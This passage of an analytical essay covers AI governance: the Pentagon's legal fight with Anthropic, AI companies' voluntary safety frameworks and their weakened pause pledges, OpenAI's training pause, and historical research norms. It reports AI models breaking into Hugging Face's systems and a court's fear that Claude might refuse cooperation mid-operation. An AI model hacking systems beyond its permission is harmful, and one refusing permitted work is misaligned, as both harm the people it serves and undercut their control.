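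The government also found Anthropic harder to replace than Google had been. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, his under-secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei about new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here". In April, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency had begun using Mythos, a more powerful Anthropic model.

### Two rulings on the designation

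The government had designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

On 27 August 2026 a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, ruled against the first designation. The law behind it covers the risk that an adversary may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a national security system. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic could alter or switch off a model once the military had it. She concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it in public, though the Pentagon remained free to buy from other companies.

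On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. The second law also mentions sabotage, but it ends with "or otherwise manipulate", and the majority held that this wording did not require malice. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the judges thought it reasonable to fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation, because it had once refused to answer questions from researchers at a government agency. The dissenting judge thought the second law required malicious intent too.

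Different wording explains part of the conflict, but the courts also disagreed about what had happened. Lin found that the government was retaliating against Anthropic for its public statements. The appeals court found no causal connection between those statements and the designation, and attributed the designation to the failed negotiations. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that the government had to win in only one court. While the September ruling stands, some contractors may have to report where they use Claude in government work and stop using it if the Pentagon tells them to.

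On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials backed the request, arguing that no company could keep a commitment to safety if every safeguard the Pentagon disliked could lead to a designation (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). On 18 November, the government opposed the request (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests rarely succeed, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects this one to, because the full court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision when Morse wrote on 20 November.

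### Did safety missions speed up the race?

A more troubling possibility is that these missions steered AI development in the wrong direction, by founding laboratories that then made the race faster.

DeepMind's founders took the dangers of advanced AI seriously long before most researchers did. Google bought the company in 2014, and Musk and Altman were alarmed that Google might control AGI. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They then helped found a new laboratory, OpenAI. OpenAI argued in its Charter that safety advocacy alone would be insufficient and that it had to be at the cutting edge itself. Some of its staff later decided that it was not careful enough and founded Anthropic in 2021, which also builds the most advanced models it can. Sutskever founded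 another laboratory, Safe Superintelligence, in 2024.

Each new laboratory gave the others another competitor. OpenAI's Charter had warned of a race without time for adequate safety precautions, but OpenAI did as much as anyone to start one. After it released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google declared an internal emergency and rushed to release a rival. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said of Google that he wanted people to know "we made them dance". Safety research also contributed to the race, because it led to better products. ChatGPT relied on training a model with people's ratings of its answers, a method that researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind had developed partly to make AI do what people want.

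Anthropic's recent history fits the same pattern. *Anthropic's AI safety paradox* (Stan, 2026) describes six months in which the company warned of a civilisational challenge, withheld its most powerful model, called for an industry slowdown and then released the model anyway. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

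The usual reply is that others would have built the same systems. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. Google also had a capable chatbot by 2021, and two of its engineers left to start their own company after Google declined to release it. Meta released chatbots in 2022, before ChatGPT. Paul Christiano, who led much of the early work on training with human ratings, argued in 2023 that simpler methods would have worked nearly as well. Anthropic had a version of Claude ready in the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly for fear of starting a race, which OpenAI started a few months later with ChatGPT.

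That reply is convincing about the long run, but less so about the timing. Google had a chatbot but good reasons to wait, because releasing it could embarrass the company and threaten its search advertising. It moved quickly only after ChatGPT succeeded. Without OpenAI, some smaller company would probably have pushed Google to act eventually, perhaps a year or two later, though that is a guess. A year or two is a long time in this field, and people worried about safety could have used it. How much the mission contributed to the acceleration is harder to judge. It helped OpenAI recruit its first researchers, but by 2022 the company also had Microsoft's money and a commercial strategy.

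Defenders of these laboratories can also argue that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, it may be better for the leading developers to employ people who study its dangers and can sometimes refuse a customer. That argument holds only if a safety-minded company behaves differently from its rivals even when doing so is against its interests. Anthropic did so with the Pentagon, but Hegseth could turn to another supplier the same day.

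## Voluntary safety commitments by AI companies and what became of them

Anthropic's limits on military use applied to a customer, but AI companies have also made promises about how they will build and guard their own models. In 2023 and 2024, many of them told governments that they would test models for dangerous abilities and protect them from theft, and some said they would stop training if their safeguards fell behind. No law required these public commitments. Several companies have since weakened the promise to stop, although one of them, OpenAI, paused some of its training in August 2026.

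### How a safety framework works

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which abilities in a model will trigger which safeguards. Anthropic (2023) issued the first one, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It modelled the policy on the graded safety levels of biology laboratories. The framework has four parts, which fit together as follows in the case of biological weapons:

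- Anthropic sets a capability threshold. A model crosses it if access to the model would substantially raise the risk of a deliberate catastrophe, compared with what people can already do with search engines and textbooks.
- Staff test models for warning signs during training, because a thief could misuse a dangerous model that the company had never released.
- A model past the threshold needs a set of safeguards called ASL-3 (for AI Safety Level 3). Criminals and other non-state attackers must be unlikely to be able to steal it, and before release, experts must try hard to get catastrophic help out of it and fail.
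- If the safeguards are not ready, Anthropic will "pause the scaling", delay the release, or both.

Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It also said that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous.

The promise to stop works only if the tests are reliable. Anthropic originally wanted its tests to include a safety margin, so that a model that passed would stay below the threshold even after a sixfold increase in scale. In October 2024 it admitted in its public log of changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026) that its tests in one area had not been designed to show such a margin, and that nobody could yet predict abilities that confidently. It had also finished one round of tests three days late. These lapses were small, and the public knows about them because Anthropic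 reported them.

### Scoring the White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the White House. They promised, among other things, to attack their own models to find weaknesses before release, protect the model weights, reward outsiders who reported flaws and help people recognise AI-generated images and sound. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

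Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting threats from insiders. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 363 of the 480 decisions (about 76 per cent). The whole team settled the rest.

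OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points (83.3 per cent), and Apple scored lowest, with 4 (13.3 per cent). The average was 53 per cent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored nothing and the average was 17 per cent. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9 per cent, but that is too high to fit its account of how many companies scored.) The next weakest area was rewarding outsiders for reporting flaws, at 34 per cent. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public safety information with the government.

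A zero in this study may mean that a company took no action or that it did not disclose what it had done. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish what they did, and a company has good reason not to describe its defences against theft in detail. Some high scores are also misleading. The average for marking AI-generated content was 92 per cent, partly because companies that made no images or sound received the points automatically.

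Even a perfect score would not show that the commitments changed anything. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but they would want to tell customers that anyway. The seven original signers averaged 69 per cent and the September group 45 per cent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. The White House had not set up any way to monitor the companies. Wang and colleagues recommend that future signers report what they did, partly so that outsiders can tell whether signing changed their behaviour.

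### The Seoul commitments of 2024

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from several countries made a more specific promise. Before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, each would publish a safety framework that defined an intolerable level of risk. As a last resort, a company would not develop or release a model whose risk it could not keep below that level. Four more companies signed later.

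Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 12 companies with frameworks of this kind, compared with 20 signatories. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the last days before the Paris summit, which suggests that the deadline affected at least the timing. France's Mistral and China's Z.ai (then called Zhipu) both signed in Seoul, but neither had published a framework by June 2026.

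### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written for the British government's 2023 AI summit, called the commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the company's policy. The commitment had an exception from the start. According to Williams and Freund, the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 version let it do so in a much more ordinary situation, when a rival was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

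Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still began by calling the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. But that version, dated 14 May 2025, also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required Anthropic to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic called the amendment minor and argued that the few employees capable of such a theft did not much affect the risk. That may be true, but the company relaxed the standard about a week before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model for which it needed to meet the standard.

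On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole policy.

| Subject | Policy until February 2026 | Policy from February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Help for amateurs making known biological or chemical weapons | ASL-3 safeguards, or a pause | Safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3, whatever rivals do |
| Security against theft by foreign states | Required for more capable future models | Recommended to the whole industry |
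| Delaying a model that lacks adequate safeguards | Promised, unless rivals were going ahead without equivalent ones | Promised for the most capable models, and only if Anthropic is clearly ahead or all its close rivals have strong safeguards |
| Plans for better safeguards | Fixed requirements for each level | A public list of goals that Anthropic can change |
| Reports on risk | Tied to particular models and safeguards | Every three to six months, covering all public models and some internal ones |

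Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) justifies the change mainly as a response to a collective action problem, in which the danger to society depends on what all developers do. It argues that if Anthropic paused and the others did not, the least careful companies would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models.

Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in an accompanying post. It had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act, but the evidence was ambiguous. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing these tests doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still unclear, and more powerful models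 were available by the time such studies finished. The US federal government had also lost interest in safety rules. Some of the security that later levels might have required was beyond any one company, and the think tank RAND had described defences against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

Williams and Freund also see a problem with the incentives the old policy created. Anthropic had a reason to conclude that a model fell short of the higher thresholds, because declaring that it had crossed one could have forced the company into a very expensive pause. A promise to stop can therefore make a company less honest when it assesses the risks of its own models.

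### Was Anthropic right to drop it?

Critics thought the company had given up what distinguished it. Landymore, in *Anthropic Drops Its Huge Safety Pledge That Was Supposedly the Whole Point*, accepts that the argument about competitors may have some truth, but asks why it should stop Anthropic from setting an example, since the political climate can change. He also points out that the Pentagon was threatening the company that same week. Duffy and Eadicicco could not establish a connection between the threat and the policy change, and the policy did not cover the two military uses in dispute. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan denied that the company had made a U-turn.

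Williams and Freund at first opposed Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause, but became more favourable. They think a real pause would have shown the world that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and that a report admitting to an unacceptable risk and then justifying going ahead will not cause the same alarm. They also worry that other companies will copy the retreat without copying the new reports. But they never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. Given that, they think it was more honest to drop the promise and explain why than to keep it and use the exception when the time came. They also note that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place.

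The collective action argument is stronger for a long pause than for a short one, because a company that stopped for years would certainly fall behind, while one that stopped for a few weeks to finish its safeguards might not. Anthropic also acknowledges in the new policy that the situation it describes, in which a careful company pauses while others move ahead without strong safeguards, had not yet arisen. Anthropic withdrew the promise before it had to keep it, so nobody can know whether it would have. In 2023 it had refused to treat other companies' dangerous models as an excuse, but in 2026 it made its own restraint conditional on what rivals do.

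Anthropic has since softened the change a little. In April it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, and in the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* it says it "would strongly consider pausing" even where the policy does not require it to. At the end of November, according to ABC News, the company postponed the initial training of its next model until January.

### The Safety Index

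Anthropic was not the only company to retreat, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. The institute gave seven outside experts evidence on nine companies, sorted into 37 indicators across six subjects. The evidence came from public sources up to 3 June and from a survey that five of the companies answered. Each expert graded the companies on the subjects they knew about and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute then averaged the grades.

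Anthropic did best with a C+, or 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4. OpenAI scored 2.28, which the index lists as a C in one place and a C+ in another, and Google DeepMind got a C. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Only five of the nine companies had published safety frameworks.

The index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" their pledges to pause unilaterally. OpenAI's revised framework, for example, lets the company adjust its requirements in response to what competitors do. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. The experts also complained that few thresholds were numerical and that it was often unclear who could stop a release. OpenAI's management can overrule its internal safety group, and the experts could not tell which body at Google DeepMind, if any, could halt a release without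 the executives' agreement.

The institute organised the 2023 pause letter and the 2025 superintelligence statement, and one of its 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed the statement. Stuart Russell, one of the graders, signed the letter. The overall grades therefore partly reflect the institute's view of what a responsible company would do. The finding about pledges depends much less on that view, because anyone can compare the companies' old and new policies, and Anthropic openly describes the change to its own. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation.

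### When a threshold made a difference

There is also evidence that frameworks have changed what companies do. The clearest case at Anthropic is the ASL-3 safeguards it switched on in May 2025. According to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a critical post from that month, company testers had found that Claude Opus 4 might help novices build biological weapons. Anthropic was not sure the model had crossed the threshold that required the safeguards, but applied them anyway. They included classifiers, which are programs that read requests and answers and block dangerous ones. Anthropic says it built increasingly accurate classifiers to comply with its policy. This is the company's own account, but it is plausible because most customers gain nothing from a filter that sometimes blocks harmless questions. OpenAI made a similar precautionary decision that July, when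 it released an agent for ChatGPT.

Some restraint had little to do with a company's safety framework. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in almost every major operating system and browser. Anthropic's policy cannot have required this decision because, as Williams and Freund point out, the company had removed the references to hacking when it rewrote the policy that February.

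OpenAI's framework has a "Critical" level for hacking, which a model reaches roughly when it can break into many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI had promised to halt development of such a model until it had worked out adequate safeguards. In July, after two OpenAI models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that the models seemed to have reached that level already.

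On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in a different, unreleased model called Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited both Astra and the Hugging Face incident as reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards throughout training.

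By then OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning, a late stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores, on its latest models intended for release. The pause lasted two weeks while staff secured the research environments and expanded monitoring. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* quotes the company as saying its largest planned run "remains on hold" while it did smaller-scale training and tests. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the two-week pause as the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety.

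The pause was only partial, since smaller training runs continued, and OpenAI has since released Astra models to the public. It was still a real sacrifice for a company in a close race. OpenAI acted on a possibility, when it could have argued that the evidence was inconclusive and carried on. However, it said in the same week that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The change could make the rules clearer, or make another pause less likely.

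### Would the companies have acted anyway?

The companies would probably have done much of what they promised the White House anyway, because they had commercial reasons to test their products and describe what they could do. The frameworks probably made more difference. Several companies published one as a deadline approached, and Anthropic had to have its biological safeguards working before it could release a model it wanted to sell. The OpenAI case is harder to judge. Any company whose models had just broken into another firm would have tightened its security, and more than a thousand AI workers had called for a way to control the pace of development that same month. But OpenAI says that Astra played no part in the break-in, and it measured Astra against a level it had defined beforehand. Without the framework, OpenAI might well have fixed its test environments and carried on training.

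Companies kept their commitments when the burden was moderate. Anthropic describes the cost of its ASL-3 safeguards as reasonable, and OpenAI's complete pause in reinforcement learning on the affected models lasted two weeks. Potentially the most burdensome promise was to stop for as long as necessary, whatever rivals did. Anthropic dropped that promise before it was tested, and the Safety Index found the same pattern at three other companies.

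Companies have justified weakening their safety promises by arguing that if they stopped, rivals would move ahead. There is little direct evidence of this so far, because no company has stopped for long. Rivals did not stop when OpenAI paused for two weeks. Four days before OpenAI disclosed that pause, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios. If OpenAI's run had stayed on hold for a year, other companies would probably have reached the same abilities first, including some with no safety framework.

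### Three states write the promises into law

A law can deal with part of that problem by binding rivals too. Anthropic says it hoped from the start that frameworks like its own would inform legislation, and Williams and Freund agree that these frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. The guidelines for recombinant DNA also went from voluntary statement to official rule, but they relied on federal grants, which AI companies don't need.

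California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers of the most advanced models to write, publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks, and to report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law also protects whistleblowing employees. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It requires similar frameworks and incident reports within 72 hours, and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027, and from 2028 it will require a yearly independent audit, which no company had promised in this form.

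These laws require what had been a voluntary practice, publishing a framework, but they leave most of its content to the company. California can punish a developer for ignoring its own framework, but the developer can rewrite the framework as long as it publishes the new version and explains the change. A legally binding framework may even discourage ambitious promises, because a company that promises less takes on less legal risk. Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties, so it can keep its goals for better safeguards in a voluntary document. The Safety Index found that as the American and European deadlines approached, five companies published or updated fuller frameworks, but several of them had weakened their pledges to pause. None of the three state laws sets a level of danger at which every developer must stop.

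### The federal framework of June 2026

The federal government has gone further in practice, though it says it has no licensing system. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release, and expressly ruled out requiring a licence. Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, including Fable 5, which had been on sale for a few days. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request.

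The legal publication Lawfare concluded in October that the result was, in effect, a licensing system. A company that declines to join the voluntary framework knows that the government can find another way to stop its product. When OpenAI decided to delay Astra, a White House official told Axios that the company had informed the administration "voluntarily". After the events of June, however, OpenAI had a strong reason to do so.

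Outsiders can't easily tell how much the framework itself matters. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about it. In their own frameworks, companies at least say in advance what should trigger a delay, even if they can later change their minds. The public has no comparable statement of what would make the federal government hold back a model, or what a company would have to do to get it released.

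## What separates the norms that changed research from those that did not

AI companies kept some safety promises and weakened others, and norms in other fields have a similarly mixed record. In the table, confidence means how well the evidence supports each row's answers. The last row concerns solar geoengineering, cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight into space.

| Norm or promise | Would the actors have done the same anyway? | Did it hold when it became costly? | Did others do the work? | Confidence |
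|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission secrecy, 1939 | Almost: it delayed papers by weeks | No | Yes, in Paris | High |
| Fission secrecy, 1940 | No | Yes, in wartime | Once, at Berkeley | High |
| US renunciation of biological weapons, 1969 | Probably not | The cost was low | The Soviet programme grew for other reasons | Medium |
| Military relevance rule for defence research, 1969 | Mostly | Congress soon loosened it | Possibly, with civilian money | Medium |
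| Recombinant DNA moratorium, 1974–75 | No | Yes, for seven months | No known case | High |
| Voluntary NSA review of papers, 1981 | Mostly | Rarely | Researchers abroad could | Medium |
| Biologists' codes of conduct | Probably | Hardly tested | Little to take over | Medium |
| Screening of DNA orders | Some companies would | Yes, though the checks were weak | Unknown | Medium |
| Bird-flu researchers' pause, 2012–13 | Probably not | Yes, for a year | No known case | Medium |
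| US pathogen funding pause, 2014–17 | No | For about half the projects | Unknown | Medium |
| No pregnancies with edited embryos, 2015 | Most would | Not in He Jiankui's case | Early signs only | Medium |
| No mirror bacteria, 2024 | No | Not yet tested | No known case | Medium |
| OpenAI's founding promises | Partly | Mostly not | Does not apply | Medium |
| Google's weapons pledge, 2018 | Partly | No | Yes | Medium |
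| Staged release of GPT-2, 2019 | Probably not | The cost was low | Yes, within months | High |
| AI conference impact statements, 2020 | Probably | The cost was low | Little to take over | Medium |
| Letter asking for an AI pause, 2023 | Yes | No | Nothing to take over | High |
| Leaving models' written reasoning alone | Perhaps | Not yet tested | Unknown | Low |
| AI companies' safety frameworks | Partly | Safeguards did, the promise to stop did not | Little sign so far | Medium |
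| Anthropic's two military limits, 2026 | Probably not | Yes | A rival took the contract | Medium |
| Secrecy about AI code-breaking, 2026 | Partly | So far | Unknown | Low |
| No outdoor solar geoengineering | Probably not | Partly | Yes, on a small scale | Medium |

Seven conditions might explain why some of these norms worked better than others.

### A small field and a gatekeeper

Restraint should be easier to agree on in a field where the leading people know each other, because requests spread quickly, but people still have to want to comply. A single telephone call led Paul Berg to reconsider his tumour-virus experiment, and the bird-flu pause needed only about 40 signatures. The nuclear physicists of 1939 were also a small group with friends in one another's laboratories, yet Joliot refused to withhold his results. Familiarity can even protect someone who breaks a norm, as when American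 scientists who knew of He Jiankui's plans objected only in private.

It helps a norm to have a gatekeeper who can refuse something to people who would otherwise ignore it. Journal editors backed Breit's fission committee but not the NSA's review scheme. The polygraph, or lie detector, allows a closer comparison, because courts and employers treated the same device differently. According to Issues in Science and Technology, an American court excluded polygraph evidence in the 1920s because scientists did not generally accept the method, and scientists later helped to keep it out of courtrooms. Employers could ignore the scientists, and by 1983 American employers outside the federal government were giving job applicants more than a million tests a year.

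Still, biologists observed the 1974 moratorium before anyone had a rule to enforce. Gatekeepers can also want the dangerous work done, as the Soviet state did when it used its control of funding for modern biology to get weapons.

### A precise limit and visible breaches

A precise limit mainly helps people who already want to respect it, though it also leaves officials less room to argue that a project is exempt. Berg's group named two kinds of experiment, so Roy Curtiss could tell which part of his work to stop. Codes that ask biologists to think about misuse have no comparable success. The 2015 limit on embryo editing was as clear as the Berg group's, since a pregnancy either begins or doesn't, but He Jiankui still crossed it.

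Precise limits can also go out of date. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose capping the number of calculations that developers may use to train an AI model, because regulators can count calculations more easily than they can measure danger. One often suggested cap is 10²⁵. But developers keep finding more efficient methods. If efficiency doubled every year, a model that needed 10²⁵ calculations today would need only 1.25 × 10²⁴ in three years. Al Ramiah and colleagues therefore want experts to revise the cap regularly.

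Visibility helped the norms on recombinant DNA research, because a scientist could not claim credit for a forbidden experiment without admitting to it. Foreign biologists could not object to Soviet weapons research that they did not know about. But visibility is of little use if nobody can respond. Google dropped its weapons pledge openly, and no outsider could make the company keep it.

### Cost, rivals and the threat of law

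People kept promises more often when doing so required little sacrifice. But those are also the cases where people are most likely to show restraint without a norm, so a norm's ease predicts whether people will comply better than it predicts whether the norm will change their behaviour. A few accepted the risk of large sacrifices, including Phil Zimmermann, who risked prison to give away encryption, and Anthropic, which risked a great deal of revenue over its limits on military use.

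Restraint can also limit what people learn. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) presents an economic model in which people learn about a technology's dangers both by waiting and by using it. Waiting preserves the option to stop, which is valuable if nobody can undo the technology later, but it delays the benefits and the lessons of use. According to the paper, the 2023 pause letter looks premature in hindsight, because stronger models had not caused significant harm and people had learned a great deal from them. That is some evidence against the letter, but a good outcome does not show that the risk was worth taking. The paper appeared in June 2026, a month before OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken into another company's systems.

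A capable rival outside an agreement can cancel the agreement's effect even if every member complies. Two researchers copied GPT-2, and Palantir took over much of what Google had given up. But members sometimes keep following a norm despite such rivals. Gene synthesis companies have screened orders for more than fifteen years while competing with firms that skip the checks. They may have kept screening because these competitors win only some of their orders, whereas an AI company fears losing its place among the leaders.

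The threat of legislation probably helped make biotechnology companies follow recombinant DNA guidelines that did not legally bind them, and prison sentences probably deter doctors from repeating He Jiankui's experiment. In cryptography, legal threats instead helped turn researchers against the NSA. Researchers seem to respond better to legal threats when they already believe the research is dangerous.

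None of the seven conditions was present in every success and missing from every failure. The absence of a capable rival probably fits the record best. In 1974, 2012 and 2024 the participants knew of no rival ready to take over the work, and by the summer of 1940 physicists in the other leading countries had mostly stopped publishing too. Fission secrecy in 1939, the staged release of GPT-2 and Google's pledge all faced such a rival.

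### How many conditions AI meets

OpenAI published its Charter and Google its weapons pledge in 2018. AI's circumstances have changed a lot since then.

| Condition | 2018 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Few actors who know each other | Partly: a few ambitious laboratories in a large, open field | Partly: a few companies lead, with Chinese developers some months behind |
| A gatekeeper able to refuse | No | Partly: the US government has held back some models |
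| A precise limit | No | Partly: frameworks set thresholds, but few are numerical |
| Low cost of restraint | Yes, for most laboratories | No |
| Visible breaches | Partly: most researchers published their methods | Partly: companies hide their methods, but some must report incidents |
| No capable rival outside | No | No |
| A credible threat of law | No | Yes, in several American states and the European Union |

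In 2018 the only condition AI clearly met was low cost, since OpenAI had no product to protect and Google could afford to lose the Maven contract. By late 2026 the only condition it clearly met was a credible threat of law. Governments had begun to gain the power to make companies slow down, but only after slowing down had become expensive.

Whoever controls the supply of advanced chips might be a stronger gatekeeper, because developers need huge numbers of these chips to train the best models. But *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. The number of chips in smaller countries is growing rapidly, companies and smaller groups are publishing efficient ways to train one model across scattered computers, and AI companies are racing to automate their own research.

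### Geoengineering as a further test

Geoengineering is a test of these conditions in a field with no arms race and, until recently, little private money. The best-known method would put reflective particles into the stratosphere, as large volcanic eruptions do. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) examines why nobody has done this. It puts the direct cost at $1–10 billion a year and the worldwide benefit at $1–10 trillion a year by the middle of the century. Large countries have held back partly because nobody has done the experiments that would show whether the risks are small. Those experiments are missing because most climate scientists oppose geoengineering, which makes funding scarce, and because environmental groups campaign against individual projects.

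According to AI Impacts, scientists had a taboo on even publishing about geoengineering until 2006, when the Nobel laureate Paul Crutzen wrote an essay calling for research. *Mapping the landscape of climate engineering* (Oldham et al., 2014) counted 16 publications on solar methods from 1990 to 2007 and 15 in 2008 alone. That is a sharp rise, but most of the wider surge in geoengineering papers in 2008 concerned removing carbon dioxide from the air. Crutzen may also get too much credit. In SRM360's *Different Takes*, the political scientist Ina Möller points out that American and British research bodies were already holding workshops and writing reports on geoengineering in 2003 and 2004.

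Outdoor experiments remained rare. Harvard researchers wanted to release a small amount of mineral dust into the stratosphere from a balloon. They planned to test the balloon and its equipment over Sweden in 2021, without releasing any dust, but the flight did not go ahead. *Companies are coming up with plans to block out the sun* (Marcus) reports that the project's opponents included the Indigenous Saami people. Harvard cancelled the project in March 2024 (Jinnah, Talati and colleagues, 2024, *Do Small Outdoor Geoengineering Experiments Require Governance?*). Its leaders gave different reasons. David Keith told The Harvard Crimson that press coverage and pressure from activists had made it harder to go ahead. His colleague Keutsch said it was time to pursue other research in the field, according to Scientific American. Both may be right, but Keutsch's account makes it less certain that opposition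 stopped the experiment.

Some companies have been less patient. Make Sunsets, a Californian start-up, has released more than 200 balloons of sulphur dioxide since 2022 and sells "cooling credits" to pay for them. LatestLY's *Why Scientists Warn of Privately Funded Geoengineering* reports that Mexico responded by banning such releases over its territory, and that the quantities are too small to affect the climate. Another company, Stardust Solutions, raised $60 million in 2025. Infobae's *Geoingeniería solar* (2026) reports that Stardust has promised not to run field tests until there are specific rules for them, but had not yet revealed what its particles were made of.

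Wagner argued in *MIT Tech Review* that responsible researchers who hold back leave "ample room for irresponsible actors". The start-ups only partly fit this argument, because Make Sunsets began before Harvard gave up, and Stardust's founders say alarm about the climate prompted them.

The norm has weakened further since then. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* describes a £57 million British government programme that will fund 26 projects from 2026 to 2029, including a few small outdoor experiments. ARIA, the agency in charge, requires the teams to consult communities first, and most of the outdoor projects are still in early planning. In October 2026 more than 250 people attended a geoengineering summit in Reykjavik, according to Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026). A few years earlier, hundreds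 of researchers had signed a call to end public funding for the field. Lazard's *Planetary Power* (2026) describes how states and companies increasingly seem to want a strategic advantage from the technology. The UN Environment Assembly has failed to adopt either of two proposed resolutions on solar methods.

Geoengineering therefore fits the list fairly well. The norm was strongest when the field was small and depended on public funders, and it weakened as private money arrived and some public funders changed their minds. But the temptation to defy the norm was probably much smaller than a benefit of trillions of dollars implies, because that benefit would be spread across the world. AI Impacts estimates that a large country acting for itself would gain only about $10 billion a year. The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports a finding that rogue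 actors are unlikely to gain control of the planet's temperature. If so, few actors could have defied the norm on a scale that mattered.

### What other comparisons conclude

AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* compares geoengineering with nuclear power and with human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. It concludes that scientists have unusual influence early in a technology's development. Politicians defer to what they take to be the scientific view, and a few prestigious people can change opinion in a small field. Regulators add caution because the public blames them for approving something harmful but rarely for refusing something useful.

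The historians and other scholars writing in Issues in Science and Technology are more sceptical of scientists' power. They argue that voluntary moratoria have "rarely, if ever, proven sufficient", especially after a technology has left the laboratory, and that the public has to take part. The two views are compatible if scientists can delay a technology early on but cannot control it for long. Geoengineering partly supports both. Scientists kept the field tiny for years, but campaigners and local communities did much to stop particular experiments.

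*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a RAND report (Vermeer, 2024), compares nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Vermeer stresses agreement on norms and control over physical things. Dozens of countries could have built or acquired nuclear weapons, but only ten did. Governments could monitor uranium, missiles and test explosions. Encryption is mostly knowledge and software, and determined users got it despite export controls. Vermeer expects a moratorium on AI to fail unless people first agree on the danger.

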